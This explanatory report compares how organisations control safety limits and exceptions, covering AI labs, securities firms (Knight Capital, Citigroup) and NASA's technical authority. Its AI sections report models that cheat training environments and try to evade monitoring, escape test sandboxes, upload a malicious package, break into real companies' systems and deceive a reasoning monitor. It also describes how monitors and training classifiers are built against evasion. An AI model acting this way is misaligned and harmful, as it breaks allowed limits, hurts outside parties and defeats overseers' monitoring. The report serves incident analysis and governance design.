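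To see how much damage such defects could do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that it knew were open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and repeatedly tried to get around monitoring so that it could cheat. It had not misbehaved to that degree before the training. All 80 environments were defective, whereas most in a normal run are presumably sound, so the experiment doesn't measure how much harm a few defective ones do. The result is still a good reason not to let an environment's owner decide alone that a defect is harmless.

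### Who may dismiss a flag

Even with the freeze, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic does not say how often this happened or which team the reviewers belonged to. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to work more closely with owners to make the flags more accurate.

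For example, suppose the retailer's software checks every change to an agent's tools and flags 200 changes a month, of which 40 have a real defect. A reviewer who dismissed all 200 without reading them would be right 80% of the time, and the product teams would welcome the dismissals.

A reviewer who clicks "false positive" may mean that the software got the facts wrong, for example because the refund tool cannot pay into a new bank account, or that the tool can do so but customers will rarely ask. It would help to separate these claims, because the second accepts a risk, which amounts to granting an exception to the safety floor. That decision should go to whoever has the right to grant exceptions.

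If the claim is about facts, the product team can best produce the evidence, but somebody outside the team should judge it. The evidence should be something this person can check, such as a test in which the tool refuses to pay a new account. For a training environment, the owner could repeat the suspected trick and show that it earns no reward. If the result is unclear, the flag should stand, because a mistaken flag delays one team, while a mistaken dismissal can affect everything that shares the model or the payment service.

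The central team could also recheck a random sample of dismissals. If the retailer's reviewer had dismissed 180 of the 200 flags, including 20 real defects, rechecking 20 of those dismissals would turn up about two of the defects. The team would know within a month or two that the reviewing was faulty.

### A security team with power over other teams' work

In early April, Anthropic's security team began a separate effort to protect the company's own systems. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and employees were using autonomous agents on a scale existing controls could not handle. Anthropic says the security team "directed" a company-wide effort, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary.

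About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Exit criteria suit this kind of effort better than an end date, which would have let teams return before finishing the work.

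If the security team really directed all this, it had unusual authority. Neither Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI nor OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group seems to have comparable power over other teams' staff. But a security team can't normally reassign 150 engineers by itself, so senior leaders probably approved the move. Anthropic does not say who approved it, or whether a product head could have refused.

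It also doesn't say who wrote the exit criteria or decided that a team had met them. Product teams would have had the same incentive as the teams that fill in Meta's questionnaire if they judged themselves, and the security team would have had a reason to keep its borrowed engineers if it was the judge.

The company made a similar move in November, this time announced by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. It delayed training its next model from November to January and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety work, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. It is unclear whether the security team could have ordered the delay without him.

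### The tests that outside partners ran

Anthropic admits that its spring effort missed evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran. It monitored some high-risk tests as they happened, but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

On July 30 the company disclosed three incidents, all from cybersecurity tests that the same partner had built. In each test, Claude had to find a secret on a fictional target's computer. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The safeguards that normally stop Claude from hacking were off, as is standard in such tests.

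In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. Separately, the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a test where the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

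Anthropic began searching its transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own break-in. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, pointed this out in a letter to Amodei and added that the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic came across a set that its first search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for longer. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

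Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or at Irregular, an outside testing firm, had noticed unusual network traffic, who was responsible for reading the network logs, and under what rules staff had to tell the company's leaders about an incident. By September 2 he had not received full answers. Because a partner ran the environment and Anthropic supplied the model, each could have assumed the other had checked the connection.

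Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to several practices. Before every evaluation, they should verify that the sandbox is sealed and have the model try to escape under close supervision. They should also confirm that each task can be solved, which OpenAI apparently did not do before its agents looked for answers at Hugging Face. Their prompts should use the instruction "You should not access the internet" instead of the claim "You do not have internet access", because a false claim may lead the model to doubt that what it finds is real.

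These practices assign most of the checking to partners, and Anthropic does not describe how it will confirm that they do it. The retailer would have the same problem if it hired a firm to attack its refund agent. It could ask to see the result of the sandbox check before handing over any credentials.

### Block first, investigate afterwards

After the incidents, Anthropic paused its partners' cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The company told Axios that the training pauses gave it time to add live monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

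The new monitor is a classifier that looks for signs that a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape it, or unexpectedly getting internet access. When the monitor flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's August rules give staff half an hour to rule out a false alarm, but Anthropic's monitor ends the task before anyone reads the alert, so on-call staff don't have to decide whether to interrupt a colleague's test.

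Ending a task at once makes sense in an evaluation, where a false alarm wastes only one run. Claude Code lets the agent try again after most blocked actions, but a model trying to escape a sandbox might use the next attempt to look for another way out. The retailer could take a middle course by blocking a suspicious refund, passing that customer's case to a person, and letting the agent continue with other customers.

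Anthropic modified the classifier for use in training to avoid rewarding evasion. If being caught simply lowered the model's score, the model could learn to evade the monitor instead of stopping the behaviour.

Anthropic's own cyber evaluations resumed once it had deployed the classifier, searched recent transcripts for escapes and moved high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes. Partners resumed under the new practices. Most of the paused training was running again by August 31, but some high-risk environments had to wait for human review and others for a better version of the classifier. Anthropic doesn't say who had the authority to restart work or who confirmed that the conditions had been met.

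### When the monitor believes the model

In a later review of its four incidents, Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the three it had studied in depth. The new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The classifier from Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three. A third kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true and reported that nobody was being harmed. Because Anthropic built the blocking monitors after it knew about these incidents, their success is weaker evidence than the third monitor's failure.

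Anthropic had made a similar mistake. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because Claude kept calling the internet a simulation. It then reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model more readily acknowledged that it might do harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased toward finishing the task, and says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

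Reviewers need the same caution when dismissing flags. If the refund agent pays a new bank account and writes "customer's identity confirmed" in its log, the reviewer should look for the identity check in the payment records, because the agent's explanation may be wrong.

The review did not establish why the models behaved this way. In August, Anthropic had suggested that flawed training environments were partly to blame. It later found examples of biased reasoning in training transcripts, but these did not become more common during training, so the environments probably did not reward this reasoning directly. They may still have contributed to the models' recklessness, the other fault the review identified.

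METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. It does not seem to have published its findings yet. Its November report on how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is separate (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

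### Who may depart from the policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, is clearer about who decides what. It covers only catastrophic risks, so it would not apply to a refund agent. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report describing the dangers its models pose, the safeguards in place and the reasons for going ahead. A Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors, also has a role.

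| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Interpret the policy, and approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model | Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Approve a Risk Report and the plans that depend on it | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Approve a Risk Report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' AI already poses | The board and the Trust must also approve |
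| Choose outside reviewers for a Risk Report | Anthropic, after consulting the board and with the Trust's approval |
| Change the policy | The chief executive and the officer propose, and the board approves in consultation with the Trust |
| Depart from a safeguard described in a Risk Report | No named role |

The third row covers the main case in which the chief executive and the officer cannot proceed alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of an earlier version of the policy, the reports also let Anthropic signal that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed.

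The policy commits Anthropic either to keep to the safeguards it has described or to track and report noteworthy changes, generally in a later Risk Report. Anthropic should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. The officer's power to interpret the policy may in practice include approving departures from those safeguards. But the policy does not require anyone to ask first or to set an end date, whereas the retailer's exception for the warehouse fire needed prior approval and had an end date. A temporary departure could be over months before outsiders read about it.

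Anthropic has disclosed small departures before. In October 2024, it said it had completed a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It said the delay had improved the tests, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The longer interval may well be better, but limits would soon stop restraining teams if a company relaxed them after every breach.

The officer is Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. A co-founder can probably refuse a colleague's launch more easily than most employees can. But he also helps lead the company whose launches he judges, and he proposes changes to the rules he interprets. The policy provides some checks on him. Staff can report suspected breaches to an executive who does not answer to him, and the people who can receive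 complaints about his own conduct must include a board member. An outside firm also reviews, about once a year, whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures.

Outside reviewers have disagreed with Anthropic on a matter of judgement. METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but that the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold by then. NDTV reports that METR also thought the public version of the August Risk Report understated how much the company's progress was accelerating.

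On November 10 Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its policy's threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic bases this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build. According to a document dated the day before, Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain about this. The policy requires an outside review if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the report's public version. It is unclear whether this requirement applies when the company has met the threshold but none of its released models has. The policy leaves such questions of interpretation to McCandlish.

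## Securities trading: desks run the algorithms, the firm controls the limits

A large stockbroking firm has much the same problem as the retailer with its 40 agents. Each trading desk runs its own automated strategies, but they all send orders in the firm's name, and the firm has to pay for whatever they buy. Since 2011, American rules have required the firm, not its customers, to control the limits on those orders. Regulators have published detailed investigations of two firms whose limits failed, Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022. These investigations are better evidence than most accounts of the AI companies' incidents, which come from the companies themselves. However, the published findings come from settlements, and Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

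### The firm whose name is on the order

Investors usually reach a stock exchange through a *broker-dealer*, a firm that trades securities for customers or for its own account. Every order carries the broker-dealer's identifier, and the broker-dealer is legally responsible for the order. By 2010, some broker-dealers let hedge funds and other customers send orders under that identifier straight to an exchange, with no checks along the way. Some relied on the customer's assurance that it had its own controls.

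The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American securities markets, thought this too dangerous. Its *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty algorithm that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would place orders worth $720 million.

The Market Access Rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires the broker-dealer to check every order before it reaches the market. The firm must reject an order that would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, past a preset financial limit. It must also reject orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range or they seem to be duplicates. Other checks block orders from unauthorised people and orders for securities that a customer may not trade. The firm must automate these checks if any electronic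 system helps carry out the trade, according to SEC staff guidance in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014). Manual checks alone are allowed only for orders handled entirely by hand, such as one that a floor broker takes by telephone and writes on a paper ticket.

The firm must keep the checks under its "direct and exclusive control". It may buy the software from a company that is independent of the customer, but only the firm's own staff may adjust a limit during the day. The SEC explained that a customer who ran the checks would be policing itself.

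The rule allows one narrow exception. A broker-dealer that handles orders for another broker-dealer might see only that firm's pooled trades, so it can't easily tell whether one person is behind a suspicious pattern. It may therefore hand over certain legal checks, such as watching for market manipulation, to the other firm if that firm knows the final customer better. It must first investigate the other firm and then specify each check in a written contract, and it remains responsible if the other firm does them badly. It may not hand over the financial limits or the checks for mistaken orders.

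The retailer could divide its checks in the same way. The refund team could be responsible for checking that gift-card purchases are refunded correctly, because it knows how gift cards work. Whoever runs the payment service should keep control of the cap on total refunds, which requires no knowledge of gift cards and protects the whole company's money.

The SEC leaves the size of each limit to the firm's business judgement. The firm should be able to show why it chose a figure, how the figure restricts losses, and how it checks that the figure still makes sense. It must review all its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

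The rule gives control of the limits to the firm rather than its customers, but it does not require the firm to separate its traders from the staff who control those limits. The SEC expects "appropriate" personnel to make any changes, so each firm has to decide whether a trading desk may loosen its own limits.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On August 1, 2012, it lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a fault in one of its systems. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the trouble began with old code in Knight's order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the market.

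Knight stopped using Power Peg, a feature of the router, in 2003 but left its code on the live servers. Power Peg used a counter to detect when it had filled an order. In 2005 engineers moved the counter elsewhere in the router and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. Knight had no written rule about unused code, so nobody clearly had the authority to decide what could stay on a live server.

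In late July 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on August 1. The code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and Knight did not require a second technician to check the installation before it went live.

Starting at about 8:01 on the morning of August 1, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. Anyone who did might still not have known what to do, because nobody was responsible for deciding whether such an error should delay the launch.

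When the market opened, the eighth server ran Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the customer's order. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not send that information to the router. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 19,000 for each order. This violated the condition that the shares traded for an order should never total more than the shares ordered, which has the same form as the retailer's refund invariant.

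A firm-wide limit could have stopped the router even if nobody understood the fault. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades were piling up, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. One trading group had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies, but the shared router had no equivalent. Nobody had effectively used the authority to set a binding firm-wide limit, although the Market Access Rule required one.

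Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Together, these positions grew by roughly $2.5 million a second on average, so even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router in under a minute.

Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened. Their monitoring tool did not display the limits or send alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off Power Peg on those servers too.

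Somebody at Knight presumably had the power to disconnect the router, but the SEC found that the firm had no clear guidance on when to do so. The engineers needed a recognised right to disconnect it before they had found the cause. Under its new rule, OpenAI similarly expects staff to pause an agent unless they can show that an alert is false.

### What Knight's reviews missed

Knight reviewed its controls before the Market Access Rule took effect and concluded that they complied. It mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, and did not consider what would happen if the router failed. The written description of the controls also left out important trading groups, so later reviewers spent much of their time correcting it.

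Knight also had an earlier warning in October 2011, when a desk accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system but did not check whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. The retailer would make the same mistake if it fixed the refund agent after a double refund but never checked whether the loyalty agent could pay twice.

In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed the annual certification. Because of a drafting error, it stated that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The chief executive did not notice, and eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error. Signing made it clear who was accountable, but it did not reveal any of the missing limits.

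Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). Its loss was about 38 times as large and probably gave other firms a stronger reason to check their routers.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares. They typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, which created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. The trader's check of the basket didn't expose the mistake, because a data feed was down and the software therefore used a price of −1. It displayed −58,000,000, which looked about right.

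A pop-up then listed 711 messages, with only 18 visible at a time. Some were for *hard limits*, which blocked an order whatever the trader did. Most were warnings the trader could override, and the trader dismissed them all with one click. The table shows how Citigroup's systems handled the basket, using figures from the *Final Notice* (2024) by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

| What happened | Orders | Value |
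|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits blocked orders that were too large | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trader overrode the warnings and sent the rest | 291 | $196 billion |
| The trading system rejected orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended orders after they had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders remained active until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

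Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled the basket. That was 0.3% of the mistaken total, but 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. A European share index fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The limits were only part of the reason the loss stayed that small. The trader had also chosen an algorithm that spread the sales over the day, so most of the shares had not reached the market when the trader found the mistake.

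The hard limits and the warnings appeared in the same box, but only the hard limits worked once the trader had misunderstood the order. A warning depends on the judgement of the person who has just made the mistake. Citigroup's warnings were also badly designed, and a single clear message might have done better than 711. But the trader then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation that gave the total as about $196 billion. Claude Code's permission prompts had a similar weakness, since testers approved plainly dangerous commands.

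A hard limit can also fail if it measures the wrong thing. Citigroup's main hard limit blocked any single order above $2 billion, so a basket of 349 orders could have reached almost $700 billion without triggering it. In London, Citigroup's only control on a basket's total value was a warning at $100 million, and because of the missing data, that warning did not show the total.

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on whole baskets since 2013. By 2022 the limit was $4 billion and would have cancelled the London basket outright, but nobody had made the London desk adopt it. A central safety team should be able to take a limit that works for one product and require it wherever the same failure could occur.

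Warnings are still useful for actions that are unusual but often legitimate. A bank may have a good reason to sell $150 million of shares at once, and a hard limit at $100 million would repeatedly block such sales. The retailer's $500 confirmation rule suits actions of this kind, but its refund invariant should be a hard limit.

### Limits that the traders could change

A hard limit is little better than a warning if the person it restricts can raise it. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, describes this problem in a different Citigroup system, which gave clients price quotes. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders changed the system's maximum trade size about 985 times without the approval of the firm's risk and compliance council, which they did not know they needed. Only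 31 of the changes were increases, so most may have been harmless, but the software let traders make decisions that belonged to the council.

In *The Citi fat finger fines and UI design*, the law firm Linklaters recommends that trading staff should not be able to relax a limit without authorisation from the separate staff who oversee risk. Ideally, it adds, the software would block unauthorised changes. For the retailer, that means the refund team's accounts should not have permission to edit the payment service's cap, however well the team knows the policy.

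Citigroup also loosened a control that suspended trading in a share after its price moved too far. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, a desk that handled clients' electronic orders raised the threshold from 5% to 15%. The change was probably sensible at the time, but nobody reviewed it for more than two years, and the threshold was still 15% when the mistaken basket reached the market. At 5%, the control would have suspended more of the orders. Citigroup restored the old threshold four days after the incident. An end date, like the 72-hour limit on the retailer's warehouse exception, would have forced someone to review the change sooner.

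A firm can remove a control by accident. In January 2021, Citigroup's business staff asked engineers to switch off some checks in its order router that another system already performed. Because of a software bug, the change also switched off the check for duplicate orders. That May, the router repeated one client's order about 600 times a second and generated more than a million orders before staff stopped it. The exchange spotted the problem, but Citigroup's monitoring staff received no alert because the alert depended on the missing check. An outside reviewer appointed after the 2022 incident found that Citigroup had tested its systems individually but not together. A test that sends a deliberately bad order through a test version of the whole system is therefore worth running after any change to the limits.

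The PRA had been pressing the industry on these points, and in August 2020 it wrote to firms about common weaknesses in trading controls, stressing automatic blocks on large trades. Citigroup assessed itself against the PRA's 11 issues and found weaknesses in all of them. It planned 59 improvements and was still working through them when the trader made the mistake. The PRA considered the failure more serious because of the repeated warnings. The warnings also give reason to doubt that a review protects anyone until somebody has the power to enforce a deadline for the repairs.

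The two British regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million in total. The PRA's share came from its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

### Who can stop and restart trading

European Union rules go further than the American one in dividing authority inside the firm. The technical standard RTS 6, which has applied since 2018, requires firms that trade by algorithm to separate the responsibilities of trading desks from those of risk and compliance staff. Firms must also have a *kill function* that can immediately cancel any or all of their orders that have not yet traded. Compliance staff must either have access to this function or be able at any time to contact someone who does.

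Giving compliance staff a direct line to an operator is a sensible compromise between giving them the switch and leaving it with the traders. The people who operate a system know how to stop it cleanly, but they may hesitate because they want it to keep running. With a direct line, compliance staff can demand a stop without knowing how to carry it out themselves. At the retailer, that line would have to work on a Saturday night, when the refund agent is busy and most managers are at home.

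A kill function cannot reverse trades, so it would not have undone Citigroup's sale of $1.4 billion of shares. Cancelling Knight's outstanding orders would also have achieved little if the router could still send new ones. The retailer's circuit breaker should therefore block new refunds as well as cancel any that the bank has not yet processed.

Somebody also has to notice that a stop is necessary. On May 2 the Citigroup team that normally watched for suspended orders was on leave, so the desk for clients' electronic orders was covering for it. That desk did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. It was answering clients' questions about the falling market and searching news services for the cause, unaware that Citigroup was causing the fall. A separate risk team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The team sent an email about the other eight 20 minutes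 after the trader had cancelled the basket, and followed up four hours later.

The team on leave also had the authority to restart suspended orders, and it had handed its responsibilities to the covering desk. If the staff there had blamed the suspensions on the falling market, they could apparently have released orders worth up to $163 billion. As with OpenAI's restart in July, whoever decides whether to restart needs to know what caused the stop, and someone covering for a colleague is less likely to know.

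### Where agents differ from orders

An order to trade shares has only a few fields: the share, whether to buy or sell, the quantity and the price. Software can multiply quantity by price, add up the results for every desk and compare the total with a limit in a fraction of a second, without any information about why the trader wants the shares.

The retailer can copy much of this for refunds. Its payment service can add up the refunds on each payment, cap the hourly total and reject duplicates. But an email has no field that records how much harm it could do. A service agent might write to a customer, "We will cover the cost of your ruined holiday," and commit the company to paying thousands of dollars without using the payment service. The retailer could limit the number of emails and the addresses they go to, but neither limit would stop that sentence. A limit on the number of posts would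 not have prevented Meta's data leak either, because a single forum post by its agent set it off.

Some actions can be made more like trading orders. The refund team could give its agent a tool with fields for the order number, the amount and the reason, and have ordinary software write the promise of compensation. The company could then limit the total that the agent offers. The agent would be less flexible, and it might still make a promise in an ordinary email, so the team would need a classifier or a person to check some of what it writes. That check would sometimes be wrong, unlike a limit on a sum of money.

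Mistaken trades are also easier to reverse than many things an agent can do. Knight could close its unwanted positions, although doing so cost more than $460 million. If an agent sends a customer's medical details to a stranger who reads them, the firm cannot undo the disclosure at any price.

The other difference is that an agent may look for a way around the limit. Knight's router kept repeating the same mistake, and an automatic block on its orders would probably have stopped it. OpenAI's agents found another route to the internet after staff closed the first one. A limit therefore has to cover every way the agent can produce the same effect. If the refund agent can also issue store credit or ask another agent to pay the customer, those amounts must count toward the same total.

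## NASA: separating control of a programme from control of its safety requirements

NASA relies more on engineers' judgement than a securities firm does. The firm can write its most important limits as sums of money and let software enforce them. A spacecraft has to meet a great many technical requirements and seldom meets them all, so somebody has to decide whether it may fly anyway.

Until 2003, the space shuttle's managers made that decision about their own programme. On February 1 that year, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's culture and structure as much as the foam.

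### A programme that waived its own requirements

The Shuttle programme controlled its own schedule, budget and technical requirements, as well as waivers to those requirements. NASA's programmes also bought safety services from offices at the agency's field centres, and a programme with less money could buy fewer of them. The safety staff's jobs therefore depended on the managers whose work they had to check. At Johnson Space Center in Houston, one official held four roles spanning the centre, the programme and headquarters, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

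NASA kept a list of 5,396 shuttle hazards, of which 4,222 were in the most serious class, where a failure would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. It had granted waivers for 3,233 of those, or 77%, because it could not redesign or replace the part. Many of these waivers may have been reasonable, since a spacecraft can't carry a spare of everything, but more than 36% of the waivers had gone ten years without a review. After that long, a waiver is hardly an exception. Citigroup's emergency threshold also became routine, in only two years.

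Foam had hit shuttles for years without causing a disaster, and managers came to treat it as a maintenance problem. After a strike two flights before Columbia's last, NASA launched the next shuttle on reasoning that the head of the mission management team later called "lousy" in an email. When foam hit Columbia, engineers asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without pictures that might have shown it. The board thought managers should instead have had to prove that it was safe. Safety staff attended the main meetings but were largely silent.

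### One authority for requirements and waivers

In recommendation R7.5-1, the board asked NASA to create an independent Technical Engineering Authority, responsible for technical requirements and "all waivers to them". Only this authority would be able to waive a technical standard. It would also analyse hazards across the whole shuttle, verify that the shuttle was ready for launch, and decide what counted as an anomaly. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also recommended giving the headquarters safety office its own money and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

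A safety group may never get to use its other powers if it cannot decide what counts as an anomaly. Once NASA managers had called foam loss a maintenance problem, they saw little reason to ask anyone's permission to fly with it. OpenAI's responders made a similar judgement in June 2026, when they took a port sweep for part of a test.

The board drew much of its design from the US Navy. In SUBSAFE, the Navy's programme for preventing submarines from flooding, a programme manager cannot change a requirement unless both the organisation that owns it and the one that verifies compliance approve. The Navy's separate nuclear propulsion programme, which has a similar split, had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. Those rockets failed 2.9% of the time, compared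 with 14.6% for commercial ones.

These comparisons suggest that independence helps, but they can't isolate its effect. The Navy also trains its people continually, keeps the head of its reactor programme in post for at least eight years, and protects SUBSAFE from most budget pressure. Any of these could explain part of its safety record.

After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission asked for a safety office with direct authority and independence from the programmes. NASA created the office but did not give it direct authority, and safety staff still depended on the programmes for money. Seventeen years later, the board investigating the loss of the shuttle Columbia found much the same weakness. The retailer could easily repeat the mistake by setting up a central safety team and funding it from the product teams' budgets.

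### From individual warrants to engineering departments

By 2005 NASA had set up the Independent Technical Authority. The administrator, who heads the agency, gave authority over technical requirements to the Chief Engineer, who passed parts of it to individual experts through *warrants*. One expert held the warrant for the shuttle's orbiter, another for its propulsion, and others for particular engineering disciplines. A warrant holder could approve or refuse a waiver, did not report to any programme manager, and charged the work to a headquarters fund. On questions of human safety, warrant holders had equal standing with programme managers, and headquarters could settle their disagreements.

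The design did not last long. In 2006 Michael Griffin, who had become administrator the year before, began moving the authority into the existing engineering departments at NASA's centres, and NASA dropped the word "independent" from the authority's name. Each project's chief engineer and the department's managers would now exercise the authority, and they reported through the centre director to Griffin.

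Griffin explained his thinking in emails to staff that April and May. He thought people were confused about who owned which requirements. Some staff outside the programmes believed they owned all of them, including those for what a mission should achieve, and he told them they did not. In his scheme, a programme manager was responsible for the programme's risks and could trade off spending, schedule and mission content. But the manager could not change the requirements for safe operation, which engineers outside the programme set.

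Moving the authority into the engineering departments had practical advantages. It gave the authority to people who knew the hardware. No warrant holder could know every detail of a shuttle system, so the holders already relied on "trusted agents" around the agency to collect and analyse data. The move also made an organisation the owner of each requirement, instead of one expert who might retire.

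But those departments also did engineering work for the programmes. An engineer might now help to design a part and later judge whether it needed a waiver, or might hold programme duties and technical authority at the same time. NASA's *Technical Authority Process* (2008) barred engineers with both kinds of duty from deciding a waiver alone. Another engineering authority, without programme duties, had to agree. The guidance cites the principle that nobody can grade their own work. The warrants had protected that principle more simply, by keeping the two jobs apart.

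| Arrangement | Who could waive technical requirements | Line of command | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle programme before 2003 | The programme | Programme manager | Programme |
| Columbia board's proposal | A single independent authority | Separate from the programme | Headquarters |
| Warrants, 2005 | Individual experts | Chief Engineer | Headquarters pool |
| Redesign from 2006 | Engineering and safety organisations at the centres | Centre directors, then the administrator | Outside the programme |

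### Who sets, meets and checks a requirement

The redesign led to the present division between *programme authority*, which covers the mission, its money and its schedule, and *technical authority*, which covers the requirements. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* lists three technical authorities, one for engineering, one for safety and mission assurance, and one for health and medicine. NASA presents this as its way of carrying out R7.5-1, although the board had asked for a single authority with sole power over waivers.

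Griffin wanted three statements before a flight. The technical authority certifies that the requirements, if met, will make the flight safe. The programme manager certifies that the spacecraft meets them. Safety staff then certify that the manager is right. This divides the work more clearly than a single signature, because a failure could come from a bad requirement, a spacecraft that doesn't meet it, or a check that nobody made.

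Safety staff can take a dispute up through the centre director and NASA's chief safety officer. The two lines of command meet only in the administrator's office, so neither the programme nor the engineers can settle a serious safety dispute by outranking the other. The programme makes the final decision on technical choices that do not involve safety requirements, unless the administrator's office overrules it, which Griffin said would be "a big deal".

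### One waiver, from request to launch

SpaceQ, a space news site, describes an unmet requirement in its summary of NASA's findings on Starliner, Boeing's crew capsule. The capsule's engines had to be able to bring it out of orbit even after two failures. The design had lacked this protection since early development, but nobody identified the flaw until shortly before the first crewed flight in 2024.

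Suppose another programme found the same flaw a month before launch and wanted to fly anyway. Under NASA's 2008 rules, the request would go through these steps:

1. The programme submits the waiver to the lead technical authority at the level where it needs approval, as NASA's *Waiver Process* sets out. That person is its single point of contact.
2. Every organisation that agreed to the requirement must agree to waive it, unless NASA has formally delegated the decision, according to NASA's *Waiver FAQs*. If engineering and safety both agreed to the two-failure rule, the programme needs both.
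3. If the engineer deciding the waiver also works for the programme, a second engineering authority without programme duties must agree.
4. The next level up in both lines of command must hear about the request in good time.
5. If the technical authorities refuse, the programme can fix the engines or take the dispute higher. If they agree, the programme manager still has to manage the added risk and answer for it.

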